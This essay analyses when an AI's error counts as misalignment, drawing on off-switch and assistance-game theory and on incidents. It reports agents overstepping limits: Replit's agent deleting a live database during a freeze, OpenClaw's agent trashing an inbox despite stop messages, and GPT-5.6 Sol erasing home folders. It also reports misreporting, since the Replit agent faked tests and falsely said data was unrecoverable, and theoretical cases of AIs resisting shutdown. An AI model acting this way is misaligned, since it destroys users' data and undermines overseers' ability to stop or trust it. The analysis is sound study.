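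On this account, corrigibility clearly adds something to good motives. Shah's argument is closer to a test of the motives themselves, since an AI that acts even though it expects its user to refuse is hardly trying to do what the user currently wants. We can criticise that AI for its motives alone. But Alpha expects the user to agree. To stop Alpha, developers would have to make it get the real user's approval before doing anything irreversible, however sure it was of the answer. An AI with excellent motives could fail to meet this requirement, so it is a second condition, separate from good motives.

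A participant in the earlier discussion, who writes as zhukeepa, thought that corrigibility runs into Dai's problem with high-impact actions, because an AI can check them with its principal only if it recognises them, and Tom's AI knows too little about what he values. Christiano disagreed that corrigibility depends on recognising them. He said that an AI that overlooks a morally important decision may destroy a great deal of value without behaving incorrigibly. His version of corrigibility is therefore easier to satisfy than one that requires the AI to recognise such decisions, but it gives no protection against mistakes that the AI doesn't know it is making.

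Kosoy would rather prove a limit on how badly an AI can do, under stated assumptions about its prior, the probabilities it assigns to different possibilities before it sees any evidence. A suitable prior would guarantee that some actions are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user carefully limited questions. Beta could not then push Alpha into acting without consulting anyone. Shah objected that developers could build the same assumptions into an intent-aligned AI. Kosoy agreed, but said that the assumptions would then provide all the safety. An agent that maximises whatever it believes its user truly wants is intent-aligned by definition, so unless developers restrict what it can believe, it could do anything and still have made an innocent mistake.

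This last argument seems correct to me, and it is the best reason to want some limit on the exemption for mistakes.

### Three places to draw the line

The limit could depend on the size of the error, so that small errors about the principal count as mistakes and large ones as misalignment. But rewards have no natural unit, so multiplying all of Tom's rewards by ten makes the AI's error about them ten times larger without changing his preferences. Regret is a better measure because it compares outcomes on a scale fixed in advance, but it depends heavily on what the AI controls. An AI that falsely believes Tom likes smoking does little harm if it recommends cafés and a lot if it manages his medical care. A limit based on regret could therefore classify the same false belief as a mistake in one job and as misalignment in another, which would be odd.

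Under a rule based on the size of the damage, most of the work would fall to the deployer, who can restrict what the AI controls or require Tom's approval for purchases. These precautions are sensible against any serious error, but they leave the AI's wrong model of Tom in place, and the trainer would have no reason to correct it as long as the damage stayed small.

Whether the AI responds to correction seems a better place to draw the line. Suppose Tom tells the AI he is trying to quit. If the AI treats its model of how he chooses as a belief, it can conclude that his breaks reflect craving and stop buying cigarettes. But if its designers have fixed *β* at 1 and made the break record its only evidence, nothing Tom says will make a difference. For that AI, "what Tom wants" means whatever the formula produces, much as it meant five-star ratings for the assistant that collected them.

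The correction should also apply to new cases. If Tom complains that the AI buys him cigarettes, and it buys him cigars instead, it has changed what it does without changing its view of what he wants.

Under this rule, Tom's small part in the repair is to say that the AI is wrong. He can't do that unless he knows what it believes, so the deployer should show him. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a robot that explains its inferred preferences in plain language, and a message such as "You seem to prefer smoking on your breaks" would let Tom object before the next delivery. If the AI can't use his objection, the trainer has to change how it learns. This division of labour works much less well for Alpha. Its user may learn of the plan too late to object, and an AI that believes its user is simulated may not take the objection seriously. The trainer would have to do nearly all of the repair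 in advance, by restricting Alpha's prior or by making it seek approval for irreversible actions.

A third rule would classify errors by their cause. If the AI was wrong because nobody had told it about Tom's appointments at a stop-smoking clinic, it made an honest mistake, and the deployer can give it access to Tom's calendar. If it was wrong because its designers assumed that people smoke only when they want to, the fault is in the goal they gave it, and the trainer must replace that assumption. This rule is the most useful for assigning repairs because it identifies what needs to change.

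But causes are difficult to establish. An engineer can find the value of *β* in a hand-written IRL program, but a large language model has no single line of code that specifies how people choose. An investigator also can't rely on the AI's behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to AIs too. An AI that wants to please Tom and believes he likes smoking will buy the same cigarettes as one that wants to sell tobacco and knows he doesn't. Telling the AI that Tom dislikes smoking can help to distinguish the two, though an AI that wants to sell tobacco might stop buying cigarettes if it is clever enough to expect the test.

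It therefore makes sense to judge whether the AI is trying to help by how it responds to correction, and to decide who should repair it by what caused the mistake. Neither will always settle what the AI should have believed. Tom might tell it on Monday never to buy cigarettes, then tell it to buy a packet on Friday night, during a craving. An AI that accepts every correction will buy the cigarettes. A trainer can teach it to notice the conflict, and a deployer can let Tom choose on Monday how it should treat his Friday requests, but Tom has to make that choice himself.

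## An AI that is unsure what its principal wants

Tom's AI is confident about what he wants, and it is wrong. An AI can also know that it is unsure, which is not in itself an error. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its principal wants something, and the principal turns out not to want it, the estimate may still have been right, since the AI expected to be wrong one time in five. Whether the AI failed depends on how it handled its doubt, since it could have gone ahead, held back or asked.

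### A reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the preferences that the reward depends on. The model consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, a discount factor for later rewards, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *h*, *r*; *θ*), where *s* is the current state, *h* and *r* are the human's and the robot's actions, and *θ* represents the human's preferences. The robot starts with a prior over *θ* and updates it as it watches the human.

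The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This formalises the de dicto desire. A robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, she makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, and a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. This works only if both players understand the hint, and most people have little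 idea what an AI will infer from their behaviour.

### What a question is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues also applied the model to shutdown. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *u* to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human who knows *u* allows the action when *u* is positive and switches the robot off when *u* is negative, so waiting is worth *u* or 0, whichever is larger.

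The robot doesn't know *u*, so it compares expected values. Acting is worth E[*u*] and waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. Since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* and never less than 0,

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

and waiting is at least as good as the better of the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that *u* could be positive and could be negative. A robot that is unsure what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if it is fairly confident that its plan is good.

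This is a case of an older result about the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley and Howard in the 1950s and 1960s. Free information never makes a rational decision worse in expectation, but questions to a principal are rarely free.

Suppose Ana has told an AI to book plays she would like, and it finds the last ticket for a new one at £20. If she wants to see the play, the evening is worth £30 to her, so buying the ticket gains her £10. If she doesn't, she loses £20. The AI estimates a 0.8 chance that she wants to go. Interrupting her at work to ask would cost her the equivalent of £2.

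Acting: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = £4

Asking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 2 = £6

So it should ask. An AI that wrongly put the chance at 0.95 would expect £8.50 from acting and £7.50 from asking, so it would book the ticket. Ana would be £2 worse off on average than if it had asked.

Asking beats acting when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost. If *p* is the chance that Ana wants the ticket, *L* is her loss if she doesn't, and *c* is the cost of asking, the condition is (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. With these prices, the AI should ask if *p* is below 0.9. (If *p* is below 0.2, it should forget about the ticket, because even a question costs more than it is likely to gain.)

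### Four reasons for an unwanted ticket

Ana comes home to find a ticket for a play she has no wish to see. The AI could have bought it for any of these reasons:

| Why the AI didn't ask | Chance it gave that she wanted to go | Loss it counted | Cost of asking | Acting | Asking | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck after a sound decision | 0.95, correctly | £20 | £2 | £8.50 | £7.50 | None |
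| Miscalibration | 0.95, but it should have been 0.8 | £20 | £2 | £8.50 | £7.50 | Better calibration |
| Too little weight on her loss | 0.8, correctly | £5 | £2 | £7 | £6 | A changed objective |
| Asking cost too much | 0.8, correctly | £20 | £5 | £4 | £3 | A cheaper way to ask |

In the bad-luck case, the AI will waste one ticket in twenty. If it never wasted any, it would be bothering Ana too often. Nobody is obliged to fix anything, and retraining the AI after each wasted ticket would make it worse.

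The miscalibrated AI made an honest mistake about how much it knew. Paul Christiano would still call it aligned, since he allows an aligned assistant to misjudge when to ask. He could not easily say the same of an AI that knew there was a one in five chance of wasting Ana's £20 but treated the loss as if it were only £5. That AI has the facts right but cares too little about her, which is a failure of motive, and would be recklessness if the loss were large enough.

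These two AIs behave the same way. Each expects to lose £1 by acting (0.05 × 20 and 0.2 × 5), which is less than the £2 cost of a question. An investigator who sees only when an AI asks and when it acts can work out the product of the chance and the loss, but not each separately. The investigator could have the AI state its probabilities in advance. If it gives 95% for each of a hundred plays and Ana wants to see only 80 of them, it is miscalibrated. If it correctly gives 80% and still books them all, the fault is probably in its objective, although the probability an AI reports may not be the one it acts on.

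### People who answer wrongly

The off-switch result assumes that the human always makes the right choice. If Ana answers the AI's question wrongly with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, asking her is worth 6 − 12*e*. If she is wrong more than one time in six, the AI does better by booking the ticket without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, when its belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

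Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*u*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*u*) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, *π*′(*u*) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choice tracks what is good for her. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

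Some questions about what a person wants have no right answer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for people who can't rank two outcomes because they have several goals at once. Ana, for example, may not know whether she wants to see the play.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot that acts on its best estimate of a human's preferences does at least as well as one that follows every order, provided its model is correct. It does strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational, because it can overrule mistaken orders.

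But a correct model is hard to get. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair and turns down plays at theatres with steps. An AI that considers only price and reviews would treat her refusals as mistakes and might start booking those plays despite her objections. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed too often, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

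"Should Robots Be Obedient?" suggests having the robot obey its first few orders regardless (ten in the paper's simulation) while checking whether its model would have led it to obey. If the robot would often have disobeyed by following its model, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. This is a sensible precaution for a trainer to build in, and it does little harm when the model is right.

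### An AI with the wrong prior

Uncertainty makes an AI defer only if the AI is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which would make the AI count the −50 as +54.

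The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, even if ordered to shut down. It is uncertain about the human's preferences, as the theory recommends, but it thinks the action is good under all the preferences it considers possible, so nothing it could learn from the order would make the action look bad. The error and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the AI could gain in all the other cases.

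Carey compares this with an AI whose programmers have hard-coded it to obey a shutdown order. The human first orders the safe action. A working AI complies and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the first step of the risky plan. The human then shuts the faulty AI down, which earns 0, so the average is 0.9. This protection fails if the AI can find a route around the point where the switch works. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even a working AI would then shut down and achieve nothing.

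An AI can also have good reason to think it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each player see only part of the situation and finds that this creates new incentives for the AI to disable its off switch. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent accepts shutdown under four conditions. Few real assistants could count on two of them: that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

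### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky's group, MIRI, developed this into an objection called "fully updated deference" on the page *updated deference*. An AI that defers because it has something to learn will stop deferring when it expects to learn nothing more. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so it can later act on what it learns. Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't help, because if no observation could reduce it, the human's order to stop gives the AI no information, and the AI acts on the average of the remaining possibilities.

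With Ana's plays, an AI that has learned her taste perfectly has no need to ask. The danger comes when an AI has learned all it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI whose makers have accidentally built it to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it might let people switch it off, because they would at least get the colour right. But it would serve its goal better by finding out the colour first and then resisting shutdown.

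Stuart Russell, who worked on both of the 2016 papers, replied that an AI could become certain of such an absurd goal only if its prior had ruled out the truth, and that an AI that is still unsure will be cautious and ask permission. He argued that even if what it learns is slightly wrong and people get only 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be far better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. The average of its remaining guesses might then be very far from what people value.

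Astral Codex Ten suggests that the main question is whether an AI could form a wrong model that nobody can correct. Tom's AI shows that it could, at least on a small scale, since no number of cigarette breaks would change its model. Russell's 99.9% figure also measures the error by its results, which nobody can check beforehand. The faulty sign in Carey's game is a tiny error in the code, but it turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

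Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty alone can't guarantee deference, although Russell may be right that a broad enough prior would make failures to defer rare. Better calibration wouldn't fix such a failure, because the AI may already be well calibrated about everything it can observe. The trainer would have to give the AI a reason to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on learning something from the shutdown, in effect making corrigibility a separate requirement.

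### Whether language models ask

Language-model agents don't usually calculate the value of asking a question explicitly, but experimenters can test whether they behave as if they did. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks by removing details, such as which file to use, from tasks that agents could already do. They then let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

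Of 100 of these tasks that involved software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% in at least one of three attempts when it couldn't ask questions, and 78% when it could. It had completed all of them when given full instructions. Models varied widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its trials on these tasks, but gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked in 73%. On a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question.

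Pu and colleagues also varied *c*, the burden of asking. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should not disturb over minor details. Over 300 trials, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Asking less when *c* is higher is correct, and the drop suggests that the model takes *c* into account, at least when somebody states it plainly.

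Agents seem to respond much less to *L*, the size of the possible loss. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of maintenance work on software systems. They varied how clearly each instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared system. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Signs that a mistake would be serious barely reduced their willingness to act.

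The agents seem to have given too little weight to the principal's loss. They may instead have been overconfident, since an agent that is sure it has the right target has little reason to worry about the stakes. But some of the instructions said only "the old one" when several objects fitted, so the ambiguity was easy to see. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also found that language models can recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. Better calibration alone would not make these models act on doubts they already have. However, Ji and colleagues ran their agents in a mode that doesn't stop for confirmation, and an agent could reasonably take that as a sign that its user didn't want questions.

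### Doubts that never arise

An AI can't ask about a restriction it doesn't suspect exists. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made 48 tasks vague or incomplete in six ways and ran five models on them in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context. When the goal was missing, agents finished 14% of the tasks. When the restrictions were missing, they finished 78%, about as many as with full instructions, but in 95% of the runs they broke a rule nobody had told them about.

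It would be unfair to blame the agents for most of that 95%. When restrictions were stated but vague, agents broke the rules in 53% of runs, which is more telling.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much full answers to the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. The success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when restrictions were missing. An agent can tell when it lacks a goal, but a task with a missing restriction looks complete to it. The principal is best placed to fix this, and the paper advises users to state permitted operations and data access first.

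### Better questions and cheaper ones

Prompting a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained models with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something useful.

Another approach is to carry out the calculation Ana's AI needed. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that plays an assistance game in ordinary language. It lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For a possible question, it simulates the user's answer, estimates how well it could act with that answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks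 only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

On simulated household tasks, this system satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also outperformed a system that always asked. When users could easily correct it afterwards, its calculations often favored acting first. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, perhaps because longer reasoning raised their confidence in a guess without adding information about the user.

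A trainer can also reward questions according to whether the answer matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this with a solver that calculates how much worse the best plan could be if the agent never learned a given fact. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a trained model that helped with software tasks as much as GPT-5 did while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. It prioritized questions that were relevant and that users could answer.

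People may also give better answers when they are asked fewer questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. Many of those requests no doubt deserve approval, but Anthropic itself saw approval fatigue as a problem. If Ana got so many messages that she tapped "yes" without reading them, asking her about the play would be worth only £2, the £4 from acting minus the £2 cost of the interruption.

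The maker of the harness can also help fix the problem. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the same five models asked for clarification in 27% of runs with one harness and in 9–11% with the other three. Retraining the models may be unnecessary if the harness gives them an easier way to ask, such as collecting minor questions into one message for Ana to read at lunch.

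## Agents that deleted data they had been told to leave alone

A principal who doesn't trust an agent to judge when to ask permission can order it to ask every time. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue both gave such orders, and their agents deleted data anyway.

### The code freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. The app's database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On the ninth day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database.

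Gizmodo reported that, in screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent said it had seen what looked like an empty database, "panicked" and run an unauthorised command. It also told him he could not get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

Two details in SaaStr's later account make the agent look less guilty. The app used one database for both test and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised, so the agent may have thought it was clearing test data. The agent also had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so its false claim about recovery may have come from ignorance rather than dishonesty.

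The Replit agent's conduct on other days looks worse. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. By 13 July the agent had overwritten the database without asking and added invented people to it. On 16 July it admitted faking test results, and on 20 July, two days after Lemkin posted about the deletion, it broke another freeze.

### The inbox

Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. It was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts. She then asked it to look through another inbox and recommend messages to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

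This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at once. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing the older part with a short summary. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction.

The agent started deleting mail in bulk. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog, and the screenshots he describes include a command labelled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list (Willison, 2026). At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

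Yue was not sure that compaction explained everything. When somebody suggested that she had given the agent other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes the exchange.

### Four explanations

An agent that deletes data it was told to leave alone may have misread the instruction, lost track of it, remembered it but given more weight to something else, or had another aim all along. The deletion would be an honest mistake only in the first two cases.

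| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Lemkin's database | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | The model received the instruction, and its reasoning gives the words the wrong meaning | Unlikely, since Lemkin had frozen actions as well as code | Possible, since the agent had permission to archive mail in other accounts |
| Lost | The instruction is missing from the text the model received before it acted | Unknown | Yue's own explanation, and the likeliest for the first deletions |
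| Outweighed | The model received and understood the instruction, and went ahead to get something else done | Fits the agent's own story | Possible, especially if the model received her stop messages |
| Another aim | The agent pursues the same unauthorised end in varied conditions, or hides what it is doing | The faked tests suggest an aim of appearing to succeed, but deleting the data didn't serve it | No clear sign |

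The most useful evidence would be the exact text each model received just before the destructive command. An investigator could then rerun the model with the instruction restored and see whether it still deleted the data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the inbox case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave a small open model, gpt-oss-120b, a mailbox and an instruction like Yue's, then filled its context until compaction occurred. A scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. When the scripted message also repeated the rule, that number fell to 13.

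The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in two of those (8%). It deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%). Losing the rule clearly made deletion more likely, but it can't explain the 13 sessions in which the agent deleted mail just after rereading the rule. The agent may have taken "continue" as permission to delete, or it may have put finishing the task ahead of the rule.

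Losing a rule in compaction seems to matter less in ordinary work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined rules that users had given coding agents in real sessions. Of the rules that came up again after compaction, the agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). The difference could be due to chance. Violations were rare, and most of those by Claude Opus 4.6 came before the first compaction, when it still had the whole conversation.

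Yue's stop messages are stronger evidence against her agent only if the model received them. It can't have lost them in the compaction, which had already happened. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that OpenClaw's software recognised a plain "stop" as a command to halt, but Yue had typed longer phrases. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The software had therefore probably treated her messages as ordinary chat, and they may have waited in a queue while the deletions ran. Tom's AI showed that response to correction is a good test of whether an AI is trying to help, but the AI has to receive the correction for the test to work.

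### Why the apologies prove little

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The exchange in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* shows that her question restated the rule, so an agent that had lost the original instruction could have given the same answer. The answer therefore doesn't rule out her explanation that the agent had lost the rule, even though it contradicts that explanation if taken literally.

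Lemkin's question was also leading. Tom's Hardware reported that he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action ..." A language model bases its answer on the conversation so far, and a contrite admission is the natural reply to an angry customer who is right about the facts. A person in that position might say they "panicked", so the agent's use of the word doesn't establish that anything like panic caused the command.

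The Replit agent's account of its own actions was also unreliable. In the same conversation, it said that it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin checked and found that this was false. Nobody could check what it said about its motives, and there is no good reason to trust that more than its claim about the backups.

An admission would be better evidence if it included details that the user hadn't supplied and investigators could check against a log. The Replit agent cited the directive about showing proposed changes. That suggests it could read the directive when it apologised, but not that the directive was in its context when it ran the command.

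### A deletion with a known mechanism

OpenAI explained a later set of deletions in more detail. In July 2026, several people reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had erased their files. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, lost most of his home folder, which holds a user's documents and settings. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* traces this loss to a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent had launched to review its work.

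OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described the usual sequence in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted. The model tries to change $HOME, the variable that stores the location of the home folder, so that it points to a temporary folder. It then "makes an honest mistake" and deletes the home folder instead. This happened most often when users had given the model full access to the computer and had not turned on the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach, or automatic review of its commands.

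None of the four explanations fits this well, because these users had apparently given no instruction about the home folder that the model could misread, lose or override. The model made a slip while carrying out its plan. It was wrong about what it was acting on, like the Claude models that attacked real systems they called simulated.

"Honest mistake" may be too generous for some of the other reports. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said that the model finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had never requested. The model got the file path wrong by accident, but its decision to start deleting things was not a slip.

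OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same month, gives much the same event a different label. In simulations of its use inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol took "severity level 3" actions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI defines these as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and its examples include deleting data. The severity scale is based on how a user would react, whereas Sottiaux was describing what the model was trying to do.

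### Counting incidents from screenshots

Most incidents leave less evidence than these. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for incidents on X, where Lemkin and Yue had both posted. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that might lead to it.

Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned an AI, used a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents:

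| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

The only score of 8 went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77.

The scoring prompt has Claude "default to mundane error" when it can't tell an error from scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rightly caution that a post may be fake or exaggerated, or the user may have misunderstood what happened. An agent that deletes the wrong files may also have failed to understand or recall its instructions. In one of their cases, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive. They accept that limited ability could explain this and most of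 the other severe harms they found.

The default has to exclude many cases because their definition of misalignment is very broad. It covers any action that conflicts with the user's intentions or the company's policy, so the assistant who buys apples for somebody who wanted oranges would count as misaligned. Only the instruction about mundane errors excludes such cases, and it doesn't always work. Their examples of misalignment include an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while "explicitly ignoring" commands to stop, which is evidently Yue's case. A screenshot can show that an agent carried on after a message was sent, but not that the model had received it.

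The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7. The increase doesn't show that agents became more likely to misbehave, since nobody knows how many sessions went well, and developers released several popular agents during the period, including OpenClaw.

The default seems right to me for a count that has to persuade sceptics. But it is a poor way to decide a single case, because it treats missing evidence as evidence of a mistake, so an agent that leaves few traces would always get the benefit of the doubt.

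### Whether the objective has moved

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition* classifies an agent's behaviour by what objective it was pursuing and whether somebody with the authority to approve that objective had done so, not by whether the agent meant well. In task drift, the agent has moved to an objective that nobody authorised. In capability misuse, the objective is still authorised, but an action goes beyond what it permits.

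Yue's case is task drift if her explanation is right, since she had authorised only suggestions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary dropped the rule and changed the task to deleting promotional and spam mail. An agent working from that summary has an objective its principal never approved, but it may still be doing its best to serve her, since the summary is all it knows of her wishes. Task drift can therefore be an honest mistake, and a changed objective does not prove a bad motive.

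Lemkin's case is harder to classify. If the agent's objective was to keep the app working, he had authorised that, and deleting the database was capability misuse. If its objective was to repair the app by changing it, he had withdrawn permission for that when he imposed the freeze, and the agent had drifted. Its conduct fits both descriptions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition* accepts that telling the two failures apart requires a model of the agent's intent, so it still has the difficulty about motives.

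Capability misuse also covers very different faults. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four coding agents the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed a file called .env.old, a type of file that often holds passwords. The paper calls this a problem of authorisation, not capability, because an agent can complete its task and still do things its user never approved. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), by contrast, agents asked to delete an irrelevant file removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which files the rest of the program used. More knowledge of the program would help these agents, while the overeager ones need a better sense of what they may do without asking.

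### What the users, tool makers and developers changed

Yue called her part a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. She had given the agent her rule only in the chat. OpenClaw also keeps a memory file that survives compaction, and the agent wrote the rule there after the incident. The written rule is a better safeguard than the agent's promise that it wouldn't happen again, although Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can break a rule it has just read. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* explains that Lemkin's company kept its main website on an ordinary publishing system, where a failure of the AI-built site could not destroy its content.

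Replit made the largest changes. It gave apps separate databases for development and live data, made it easier to restore lost work, let the agent read its documentation, and added a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund, as NDTV reported.

Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. But when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to the live one. An agent could presumably still destroy live data if it deleted a development table and the user published without checking. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

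OpenClaw's makers added the new stop phrases and later released a fix for "silent context loss" during resets and memory searches. Wang and colleagues propose a more direct remedy for compaction. In their tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of users' rules. When a separate program copied the rules from the conversation and attached them to the summary, more than 90% remained.

A tool maker could also stop relying on the model's memory. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) suggests recording a user's consent as structured data, so that software can identify any deletion that lacks it. This could have exposed each unapproved deletion in Yue's inbox if her agent had deleted mail through a structured tool, whose effects software can check, instead of running terminal commands. Shumer's case raises a similar problem, because approving a command doesn't reveal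 which files it will delete.

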